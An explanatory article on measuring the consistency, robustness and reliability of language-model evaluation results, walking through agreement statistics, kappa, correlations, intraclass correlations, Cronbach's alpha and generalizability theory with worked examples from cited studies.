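# Measuring the consistency and robustness of AI model outputs across conditions and datasets

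## What consistency, robustness and reliability mean

A large language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment. Testers usually measure how good a model is by asking it a fixed set of questions, scoring the answers and reporting the average. That average can change even when the model doesn't, because the model can answer a question differently on a second run or when the question is reworded, and scorers can disagree about the same answer. Researchers who study consistency and robustness measure how much results change in these ways and try to work out why.

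In an invented example, a tester asks a model for the capital of Australia five times in the same words and gets Canberra each time. She then words the question in five different ways and gets Canberra three times and Sydney twice. The question comes from a set of 100 geography questions, and the model answers 80 of them correctly. On a second set of 100, which another team wrote, it answers 60 correctly. If she had only repeated the question, reworded it or compared the two sets, she could have called the model stable or unstable depending on which test she ran.

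An *item* is one question or task in a test. A *condition* is anything about the test that can vary while the item stays the same: the run, the wording, the format, the surrounding context, the judge (a language model that scores other models' outputs) or the harness (the software around a model, with its system prompt, tools, memory handling and control loop). *Consistency* is the extent to which a model gives the same output, or earns the same score, when an item is repeated under the same or an equivalent condition. *Robustness* is the extent to which performance holds up when conditions or data change in a way that should not matter, or that the model should be able to handle. The two overlap. Asking a question in five wordings can measure consistency, if the tester compares the answers with one another, or robustness, if the tester counts how many are right.

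The score may have fallen from 80 to 60 because the second set is harder. Before she blames the model, the tester needs to know how far the scores of other models, or people, drop between the two sets.

*Measurement reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the models rather than measurement error. It depends on both the test and the group of models tested. If rewording the geography test moves each model's score by ten points, and the models differ by two, the test cannot rank them. *Operational reliability*, the engineering sense of the term, is how dependably a system does its job in use. *Validity* is whether a score measures what its users take it to measure.

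### Having one property without the others

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models four-option questions from six public test sets, or benchmarks. On every benchmark, six of the weakest models had accuracies within a percentage point of one another, always between 22% and 27%. The most likely explanation is that each of them picks the same option number for every question. Such a model is perfectly consistent, and rewording the questions doesn't lower its accuracy, but its answers carry no information about which option is correct.

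A model can answer consistently and still be wrong, and this is also true of more capable models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated one answer to each question with randomness switched off and fifteen more with it on. They called an error self-consistent when all sixteen answers were wrong and meant the same thing. On science questions, these errors were about as frequent or slightly more frequent in larger Qwen and Llama models, while errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer. Those models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

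A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. Rewording the statements changed most models' answers no more than it changed people's. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency much more, so the overall reliability was moderate. But models with lower sexism scores tended to use more gender-stereotyped language when they wrote reference letters. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter may not.

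Measurement reliability and consistency can each occur without the other. A test may rank models dependably even when their individual answers vary, because the variation largely averages out over thousands of items. It may also fail to rank very consistent models dependably if they are so close in ability that the remaining noise is larger than the gaps between them.

On operational reliability, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong, although no component appears to have failed in isolation. A good score for the language model alone would not have revealed the problem. Conversely, a system of modest ability can be highly dependable if its users keep it to the tasks it handles well.

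### The table behind the studies

Nearly every study in this field works from the same kind of table, with one row for each answer. For the invented example, and a second model, a few rows might look like this:

| Model | Item | Condition | Run | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Capital of Australia | Original wording | 1 | Canberra | 1 |
| A | Capital of Australia | Original wording | 2 | It's Canberra. | 1 |
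| A | Capital of Australia | Third wording | 1 | Sydney | 0 |
| A | Highest mountain in Africa | Original wording | 1 | Kilimanjaro | 1 |
| B | Capital of Australia | Original wording | 1 | Melbourne | 0 |

The run has its own column because it is the only condition that changes even when the tester doesn't deliberately change anything. Different kinds of study compare different rows.

| Kind of study | What stays the same | What the study compares |
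|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Model, item, wording, settings | Runs |
| Changes of wording, format or harness | Model, item | Conditions |
| A second judge | Model, item, output | Scores for one output |
| Questionnaires on traits and values | Model, trait | Items about the trait, and contexts |
| Tests on new data | Model, condition | Averages over different groups of items |
| Comparisons of many models | Items, conditions | Models |
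| Observation of systems in use | At best, the system | Rows that nobody planned |

The robustness check in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) is a pure example of the first kind. It repeats each of 200 test instances five times with identical prompts and settings, and records the share of runs that agree with the most common result. The mean share was 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.83 for Mistral Large, but each model had only about fifteen instances, too few to say much about how the models compare.

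A study can separate the effects of different influences only if it varies them separately. If each wording is run only once, a changed answer may come from the wording or from chance. A new dataset contains different items, so a study can check whether the model performed as well on it, but not whether it gave the same answers. Logs of real use are the hardest to interpret because the request, the context and often the model version all change from one row to the next.

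### Four levels of sameness

"The model gave the same result" can refer to the output, correctness on each item, the average score or the ranking of several models. If every output is identical and the scoring does not change, then each item's correctness and the average score are identical too, as is the ranking if this holds for all the models. However, an identical result later in this list does not guarantee identical results earlier in it. Results that are nearly the same in one of these senses can still differ in others, whether earlier or later in the list.

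Consistent output can mean the same text or the same answer. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on identical questions at temperature zero, which should make a model always pick its most probable next word. On puzzles about the order of three objects, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but the same text for only 36.8%. On college mathematics, it gave the same answer every time for only half of the questions. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found far less variation on other tasks. Across 500 pairs of a question and a text, with 50 runs each, the wording differed about 1% to 7% of the time, and a language-model judge treated more than 99% of the outputs as equivalent. The last figure depends on what the judge counts as equivalent. A program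 that reads the output can fail because of a format difference that a person would ignore.

**Correctness on each item** can stay the same when the output changes. Sydney and Melbourne, for example, are equally wrong as answers to a question about Australia's capital. A model can also change which questions it gets right and keep the same average. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with paraphrase sets, which are several wordings of one item that should all ask the same thing. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o was right on 79.2% in the original wording and on 79.2% by majority vote across the wordings, but the two results differed on 9.7% of the problems. Because the totals were equal, about one problem in twenty went from right to wrong, and as many went from wrong to right.

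Some of the flips in figures like these may be rerun noise. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding so that only the wording would vary, but Atil and colleagues found that GPT-4o changes answers between identical runs even at temperature zero. Other flips may be between a wrong answer and no answer. Faghih and colleagues found that a small Qwen model changed label on 23.1% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, with no change in accuracy. The labels for that dataset were correct, incorrect and not attempted. An even smaller Qwen model got nothing right either time on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, yet changed label on 9.1% of them, so those changes were all between incorrect and not attempted.

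An average score can stay the same while individual results change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. The success rate was near 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases stayed the same for only 33 of the requirements, and even for those the cases themselves may have differed. An average also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. An agent (a model that carries out tasks step by step with tools) may fail on the same tenth of its tasks every time, or on a random tenth. Its average is 90% either way, but users can learn which tasks not to give it only if it fails on the same ones.

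Lunardi and colleagues found that most of their 34 models scored lower on reworded questions than on the originals, but the order of the models barely changed. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, stayed above 0.9 on every benchmark. A drop that is about equal for all models doesn't change their order. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports small score changes but large changes in rank. Across three prompts, the typical model's overall score moved by only 14% of the gap between the best and the worst of 15 models, yet individual models moved by up to seven places overall and up to ten on one measure of text similarity. When scores are close together, small, uneven shifts are enough to reorder the models.

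The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lunardi and colleagues compared the original ranking with one from the median of 1,000 random mixtures of wordings, which smooths out the effect of any one wording. *MÖVE* compares individual prompts, which range from generic to specific and so are not strictly equivalent.

### Where the ideas come from

The concept of measurement reliability comes from mental testing. The British psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that random error in two tests makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is. In 1951 Lee Cronbach published coefficient alpha, still a common measure of how well the items of one test correlate with one another. Jung and colleagues repeat a rule from this tradition, that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity. Alpha is hard to apply to language models, though, because it needs a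 sample of individuals who differ from one another, and nobody has settled whether one model counts as an individual or as a whole population. Jung and colleagues left alpha out for that reason.

Measurement science distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. JCGM's *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, defines a repeatability condition as one where measurements are repeated within a short time with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. Reproducibility is the agreement that remains when locations and operators change. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* places intermediate precision between the two, where the procedure and location stay the same over a long time but the operators or equipment may change. For a language model, repeatability corresponds roughly to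 a rerun within minutes, intermediate precision to a rerun by the same team months later, and reproducibility to a test by another laboratory.

The correspondence is loose because a steel rod keeps its length between measurements, whereas a model can produce two different answers. A rerun therefore mixes variation in the model's answers with variation in the measuring. The original model may also no longer be available. Two of the models in *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) have names that don't include a date, so someone who repeats the study could unknowingly test a different version.

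The concept of operational reliability comes from safety engineering. NIST, the American standards institute, uses an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Average accuracy on a benchmark does not measure how long a system will work without failure, and it gives little information about the conditions in which it will work. Pan and colleagues therefore ask that anyone calling an AI system reliable define failure, state the circumstances in which the system will work, and provide evidence from the exact configuration in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear power for a four-part scheme that includes consistency and robustness.

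### When variation is wanted

Variation is not always a fault. Someone who asks for ten slogans wants ten different ones, and users can raise the temperature to get more variety. Rabanser and colleagues score agents partly on whether they take similar steps each time, which helps auditors, but they advise dropping that measure for open-ended creative work. What varies also matters. A model can explain a proof differently on each run, but it should still prove the same theorem.

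Other answers should change with the context, even when the wording of the question stays the same. The right reply to "What is the speed limit on motorways?" depends on the country, and a good answer about a medicine depends on what else the patient takes. A model that ignored context would score very well on any test that counts only unchanged answers, as do the models that seem to always pick the same option. Testers can guard against this by adding changes that *should* alter the answer and checking that they do.

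Questions of value or advice often have no correct answer, so a tester can see that a model's answer changed without knowing whether it should have. Even with factual questions, testers must decide which changes should not affect the answer. Faghih and colleagues filtered their rewordings with two automatic checks, then asked people whether about 1,250 pairs of questions "ask the exact same thing". Agreement ranged from 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset. In the few remaining pairs, a different answer may be right because the rewording changed the question.

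## The statistics used, and what each one misses

Two correct summaries of how results on the same items vary across conditions can support opposite conclusions. Labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" need different statistics from numerical scores such as accuracy. For scores, the choice also depends on whether the tester cares about the exact values, the gaps between models or only the models' ranking.

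### Percent agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of items that receive the same label twice. If two runs label 100 replies and match on 94, agreement is 94%.

There are several ways to count agreement across more than two runs. Suppose a tester asks a model for Australia's capital five times, and it answers Canberra four times and Sydney once. The most common answer makes up 80% of the runs. Six of the ten possible pairs of runs match, so pairwise agreement is 60%. If the tester counts only items on which every run agrees, this item scores zero. The all-or-nothing count also tends to fall as the tester adds runs, because each new run is another chance to differ. The same is true of pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts. Agreement rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both counted agreement in the same way.

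Percent agreement also counts matches that happen by chance. If two runs independently label a random 95% of the replies "safe", they will still match on about 90% of them.

### Kappa

The American psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for lucky matches. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when agreement is no better than chance, and negative when agreement is worse than chance.

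Suppose two runs label 100 replies. Both label the same 92 "safe" and the same 2 "unsafe". They disagree on the other 6, with each run labeling three of them "safe" and three "unsafe".

1. The runs match on 92 + 2 replies, so Po = 0.94.
2. Each run says "safe" on 95 replies and "unsafe" on 5.
3. By chance, both would say "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95 of the replies and "unsafe" on 0.05 × 0.05, so Pe = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905.
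4. κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095 = 0.37.

If half the labels had been "unsafe", chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 94% would have given a kappa of 0.88.

Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels, and in 1971 Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to more than two. In *Fleiss's kappa*, Po is the share of label pairs that match, averaged over the items. Pe is calculated by squaring each label's share in the whole dataset and adding the results.

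Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, used Fleiss's kappa to compare prompts. They asked models questions using 12 prompt templates and had people mark the answers right or wrong. For GPT-4.1-mini, kappa across the templates was 0.79 on both a mathematics benchmark and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But the model got the same mark under all 12 templates on 68% of the mathematics questions and 88% of the SimpleQA questions. This is probably because most of its SimpleQA answers received the same mark, which raises the agreement expected by chance, so the same kappa requires more raw agreement.

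Each of those kappas comes from only 50 questions, so it needs a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. Kilem Gwet's *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss' Generalized Kappa* shows that the variance formula in widely used software, including SPSS, is not valid for calculating confidence intervals, and proposes a replacement.

When labels have an order, such as scores from 1 to 5, testers often use *weighted kappa*, which gives partial credit for near misses. With the most common weights, the statistic can be high even when few scores match exactly.

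### The dispute over rare labels

A kappa of 0.37 seems low for two runs that match on 94 of 100 replies. Statisticians have argued about such cases at least since 1990, when Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the problem. Gwet argues that kappa overstates chance agreement. Both runs may label 95% of the replies "safe" because 95% of them are safe, and those matches are not luck. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, he holds that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5.

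Gwet's AC1 has the same formula as kappa except for the chance term. With two labels, that term is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of one label. In the example, it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.93.

AC1 can be high even when the two sets of labels are unrelated. If two runs each flagged 5% of the replies at random, kappa would be about 0 but AC1 would be about 0.90. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes a similar invented example. Two raters both say "yes" on 90 of 100 cases and disagree on the other ten, which gives a kappa of −0.05 and an AC1 of 0.89. If "no" meant a flagged reply in a safety test, the two runs would never have flagged the same reply.

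Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, also object to interpreting the two statistics on the same scale. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* uses one scale for both when it reports agreement on diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. It calls one pair of raters' kappa of 0.57 "moderate" and their AC1 of 0.76 "substantial". Those labels come from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch devised for kappa. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary even for kappa.

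For a safety test, the low kappa is the more useful warning, because the rare label is the one that matters. But kappa here depends on very few replies. If both runs had flagged one of the six replies they disagreed on, kappa would have been 0.52 instead of 0.37.

Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy is to report agreement separately for each label. For "unsafe", this is twice the number of replies that both runs flagged, divided by the total number of flags across both runs: 4/10, or 40%. For "safe", it is 184/190, or 97%. Together, these figures show that the runs agree about safe replies and mostly disagree about unsafe ones, which neither 94% nor 0.37 shows alone.

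Kappa can also rise when two raters use the labels at different rates. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, the raters agree on 60% of cases. Kappa is 0.13 when they say "yes" 60% and 70% of the time, but 0.26 when they say it 60% and 30% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is lower when the rates are further apart, so the same observed agreement produces a higher kappa. A tester who compares the kappas of two judges should therefore check how often each judge uses each label.

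### Pearson's and Spearman's correlations

*Pearson's r* measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line. If x and y are a model's scores under two conditions, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and it runs from −1 to 1. The line can have any slope and height, so r does not change if every score in one set falls by 20 points or by half.

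*Spearman's rank correlation* is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. When there are no ties among K models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [K(K² − 1)]

Suppose five models take a test under two prompts:

| Model | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 |

Both correlations are exactly 1, although every model lost 20 points. They are enough for a tester who only wants to know which model is best. They would mislead someone who compares one model's published score under prompt A with another model's score under prompt B, because the third-best model under A appears as good as the best model under B.

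In 1986, the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman warned against using correlation to show that two measurement methods agree. They recommended plotting the difference between the two measurements against their average, and reporting the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, a range that should contain about 95% of the differences. In this example every difference is 20, so the shift is obvious.

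Spearman's correlation is less sensitive than Pearson's to one extreme model, but it ignores the size of the gaps between models. If two models with accuracies of 80.1% and 80.0% swap places, the correlation falls as much as if they had been 20 points apart. A swap has more effect when there are fewer models, so one swap between neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.80 with four models, but only to 0.96 with seven.

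### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that lies between the things measured. Some versions also take account of shifts like the 20-point drop. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain the versions with a simple model of how a score arises. Applied to language models, it is

score = overall mean + model's true difference from the mean + shift due to the condition + noise

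The shift is the same for every model under a given condition, and the noise is whatever remains. Each part except the overall mean has a variance, which gives two main versions of the ICC:

consistency ICC = model variance / (model variance + noise variance)

absolute-agreement ICC = model variance / (model variance + shift variance + noise variance)

In this setting, "consistency" means that models keep the gaps between them.

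For the five models above, the calculation is short:

1. The gaps between models are identical under both prompts, so the noise variance is 0.
2. The models' averages over the two prompts are 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40. Their variance is (400 + 100 + 0 + 100 + 400) / 4 = 250.
3. The prompts' averages are 70 and 50. Their variance is (100 + 100) / 1 = 200.
4. The consistency ICC is 250 / 250 = 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 250 / (250 + 200) = 0.56.

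With real data, some of the variance in step 2 comes from noise that has not averaged out, so the tester subtracts the noise variance divided by the number of conditions. In step 3, she subtracts the noise variance divided by the number of models.

The consistency ICC is stricter than Pearson's r. If prompt B had halved every score instead of lowering it by 20 points, r would still be 1, but the consistency ICC would be 0.80 because the gaps between prompt B's scores would have shrunk.

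An older version, the one-way ICC, doesn't separate shifts from noise. It suits repeated runs, because run 3 on one item has no particular connection to run 3 on another, but it doesn't suit prompts, because a prompt can shift every score together. Liljequist and colleagues call it invalid when there is a shift of any importance. For the five models, it comes to 0.43.

The same ratings can produce very different ICCs depending on the version used. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, give a hypothetical example in which three judges rate ten counsellors. The judges keep the same gaps between counsellors, but their average ratings are 3, 5 and 7. The consistency ICC is 1.00, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.36 and the one-way ICC is 0.18. Tinsley and Weiss advise counting differences between judges as error when people rated by different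 judges will be compared. The same reasoning applies to a leaderboard that combines scores from different harnesses.

A report of "ICC = 0.8" is ambiguous unless it states which form of the ICC was used. *Intraclass correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) gave guidelines for choosing among six forms, and Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong later extended the list to ten. Some of the extra forms apply to the average of several measurements, which is more reliable than a single one. Generalizability coefficients extend this to several sources of error at once. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) recommends choosing the form based on the study's design and always stating it. Liljequist and colleagues instead recommend calculating all three single-measurement versions. If they are nearly equal, there is probably no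 important shift in scores. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher than the absolute-agreement ICC, there probably is one, and both should be reported. Calculating all three seems safer for language models, since a tester rarely knows in advance whether a new prompt will shift every score.

An ICC can also compare tasks instead of models. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each task and calculated how much of the variance in each agent's results came from differences between tasks. On the 26 hardest questions in their sample from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that often need tools, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 with web search had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable.

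Their figures don't support the first part of that conclusion in its ordinary sense. When scores are only right or wrong, the total variance is about accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which gives 0.062 for GPT-4o and 0.247 for GPT-5. The part that lies within tasks is the total times (1 − ICC), or 0.043 and 0.092. Doubling that gives the chance that two runs of the same task get different scores, about 9% for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results changed about twice as often. GPT-5's ICC is higher because its success rates differ more from task to task, whereas GPT-4o failed almost everywhere. An agent that succeeded 99% of the time on every task would have an ICC of zero. A high ICC of this kind is still useful, since it means that failures are predictable.

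### The standard deviation across conditions

The *standard deviation* (SD) across conditions shows how much one model's average score moves, in the same units as the score itself. If A is the accuracy under each of n prompts and Ā is their average, then

SD = √[Σ(A − Ā)² / (n − 1)]

Hua and colleagues calculated the SD across 12 templates for Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions. It was 28 percentage points when they scored the model by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, and 0.5 points when a language-model judge read the written answers. An SD therefore depends on the whole procedure, not only on the model. The choice of judge also affected the SD for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was 2.0 points when the model judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

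A small standard deviation (SD), like any stable average, can hide changes in individual answers. When the SD is large, the cause may be one bad prompt or moderate changes across many. For example, eleven prompts at 80% and one at 20% have the same average (75%) and SD (about 17 points) as six prompts at about 92% and six at about 58%. The lowest score distinguishes the two cases, since it is 20% in the first and about 58% in the second.

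The SD also doesn't show whether two models will change places. With the judge's scores, a small Llama model averaged 82.6% and a small Mistral model 83.5%, each with an SD of about one point. The 0.9-point gap may be quite stable if the same prompts help both models, but the order will change often if different prompts help each one. The tester needs the SD of the prompt-by-prompt difference between the two scores.

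A standard deviation estimated from a few prompts is uncertain. If scores follow a bell curve, its typical error is about 20% of its value with 12 prompts and about 50% with three.

### Similar models make a test look worse

Measurement reliability is the true variance between models divided by the total variance. Suppose a test has an error variance of 25, which means that a model's score is typically off by 5 points. If the true variance between models is 100, reliability is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80. On more similar models, with a true variance of 10, the same test has a reliability of 10 / (10 + 25) = 0.29. Reliability is much lower even though the test is just as precise, an effect statisticians call *range restriction*.

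Another of Tinsley and Weiss's invented sets of ratings shows how low the ICC can be even when judges give similar ratings. Three judges rate ten counsellors on a nine-point scale. All their ratings fall between 3 and 5, so no two judges differ by more than two points about anyone, yet the one-way ICC is −0.11. (A true ICC of this kind can't be negative, but an estimate from a small sample can.) The judges may be unreliable, or the counsellors may be alike. To find out which, Tinsley and Weiss suggest having the same judges rate people who are known to differ.

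Range restriction probably affects Hua and colleagues' results too. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the average Spearman correlation between templates was 0.15 when they scored answer probabilities for four small open models, and 0.90 when they used the judge on seven models, including three commercial ones. Using the judge on the same four models gave 0.50, so the change in scoring method accounts for the rise from 0.15 to 0.50, and the extra models account for the rest. Stronger models widen the range of scores, and two models trading ranks lowers the correlation less among seven models than among four.

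Koo and Li warn that a low ICC can reflect a lack of variety among the subjects measured, and suggest using at least 30 varied subjects and three raters. Under those conditions, they call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. They apply these cut-offs to the whole confidence interval, not just to the estimate. Many studies of language models include fewer than 30 models, so the labels are less meaningful for those studies. Reporting the error in points alongside the ICC avoids much of the confusion, because a lack of variety among the models doesn't affect the error.

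### Noise weakens correlations

The effect that Spearman described in 1904, in which random error weakens correlations, is called *attenuation*. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.52, and a perfect correlation appears as only 0.65. A weak correlation between a questionnaire and a model's behaviour may therefore mean that the two are barely related, or that one of them is measured badly.

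Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but the result depends heavily on the reliabilities they use. If the tester in this example wrongly put the first measure's reliability at 0.4, she would correct the observed 0.52 to 0.98. An even lower estimate can push the "corrected" correlation above 1.

The formula also fails when the two measures share errors. If the same judge scores both tests and gives long answers higher scores, verbose models will do well on both. The observed correlation can then be higher than the true one.

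### Correlations over a few models

A correlation across models has only as many data points as there are models, however many questions each one answered. The usual way to calculate its confidence interval is Ronald Fisher's transformation:

1. Convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].
2. Add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of models.
3. Convert both ends back to correlations.

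For r = 0.6 and ten models, z is 0.69 and the margin is 0.74, so the interval on the z scale runs from −0.05 to 1.43. Converted back to r, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a very strong one.

| Observed correlation | 10 models | 15 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.41 to 0.78 | −0.25 to 0.70 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 0.6 | −0.05 to 0.89 | 0.13 to 0.85 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
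| 0.8 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.49 to 0.93 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

These intervals assume that the models are independent and that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Models from the same family often share training data and methods, so ten of them may carry less information than ten unrelated models, in which case the intervals are too narrow.

One way to get more data is to test each model under many settings. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour, using about 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt for each model. A correlation of 0.4 over 54 independent observations has an interval of about 0.15 to 0.60. The paper pooled many such correlations and found an average of 0.25, with a narrower interval of 0.22 to 0.28.

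The narrow interval describes the average, but the models varied widely. The pooled correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The spread between models is therefore a better guide to what to expect from a twelfth model. The correlations also show only whether one model's answers and behaviour move together when its settings change, not whether models with higher questionnaire scores behave differently from models with lower ones.

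### Cronbach's alpha

*Cronbach's alpha* estimates how reliable a total score is from how strongly the items in the test vary together. For a test with k items,

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)]

If scores on the items vary together, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and Cronbach's alpha is high. Alpha equals the consistency ICC for the average of k measurements, with items in place of conditions. It therefore isn't affected if some items are harder than others, as long as the difference is the same for every model.

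Researchers often take a high alpha as evidence that all the items measure one thing. That doesn't follow, because alpha depends on the average correlation between items and on their number. When all items have the same variance and r̄ is the average correlation between them, the formula becomes

α = k r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) r̄]

Alpha can be high even when a test measures two unrelated abilities. Suppose a test has ten arithmetic questions and ten history questions. The correlation is 0.5 between any two questions on the same subject and zero between questions on different subjects. Of the 190 pairs of questions, 90 are on the same subject, so the average correlation is 90 × 0.5 / 190 = 0.24, which gives an alpha of 0.86. To find out how many things a test measures, researchers need to look at the pattern of correlations, for example by using factor analysis to find groups of questions whose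 scores vary together.

A long test can also have a high alpha even when its items are weakly correlated. With an average correlation of 0.1 between items, alpha is 0.36 for five items and 0.92 for 100. Benchmarks often have hundreds of items, so a high alpha is easy to reach.

Items can also vary together for reasons other than their content. If some models tend to agree with any statement and others tend to disagree, their answers to unrelated statements will correlate, and alpha will rise. Reversing the wording of some statements helps to reveal this. Alpha also usually comes from a single run under one prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the models would keep their scores under another prompt.

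### Matching the statistic to the question

| Question | Statistic | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How often do two runs give the same label? | Percent agreement | How often each label occurs, and how matches were counted |
| Do labels match more often than chance would predict? | Cohen's kappa for two sets of labels, Fleiss's for more | The raw counts and the agreement on each label |
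| Do two sets of scores follow a straight line? | Pearson's r | The mean difference, the number of models and a confidence interval |
| Do models keep their order? | Spearman's correlation | The number of models and the gaps between their scores |
| Do models keep the gaps between them? | Consistency ICC | The shift between conditions and the range of models |
| Do models get the same scores? | Absolute-agreement ICC | The typical difference in points and the range of models |
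| How far does one model's average move? | Standard deviation across conditions | The number of conditions, the lowest score and the scoring method |
| Do the items together give a reliable total score? | Cronbach's alpha | The number of items and the pattern of correlations between them |

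## Splitting the variation among questions, prompts, judges and runs

An ICC separates real differences between models from the effects of one kind of condition, such as the prompt. But a benchmark score usually depends on the questions in the test, the wording of the prompt, the judge that scores the answers, and chance differences between runs. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much each of these contributes to the variation in scores. A tester can use the estimates to decide whether to add more questions, judges or runs.

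### From a small pilot to a larger test

The tester first decides what she is measuring. On a leaderboard it is usually the *system*, which means a model together with its prompt and settings. She then runs a small pilot in which every system answers every item and every judge scores every answer, preferably more than once. If she also wants to measure variation among prompts, every system answers every item under every prompt. Because the pilot includes every combination, she can estimate how much of the total variation in scores is due to each source, which is called that source's *variance component*. She then projects the error of any larger test by dividing each component by the number of items, prompts, judges or runs that the larger test would average over.

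Some of the variation does not affect comparisons between systems. If a question is equally hard for all of them, or a judge is equally strict with all of them, they all lose the same number of points and the gaps between them stay the same. *Interactions*, where a question or a judge favours some systems over others, do change the gaps. Suppose one judge gives system A an average of 4.0 and system B 3.0, while another judge gives A 4.0 and B 3.6. Both judges prefer A, but they disagree by 0.6 about the gap. In a table of two systems and two judges, the estimate of the system-by-judge variance is this disagreement squared and divided by four, or 0.09, minus the amount expected from noise in the four averages alone. The estimate can be negative when the true variance is close to zero, and analysts usually treat a negative estimate as zero.

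If the test varies items, judges and runs, then

generalizability coefficient = V(s) / [V(s) + V(si)/nᵢ + V(sj)/nⱼ + V(sij)/(nᵢnⱼ) + V(e)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)]

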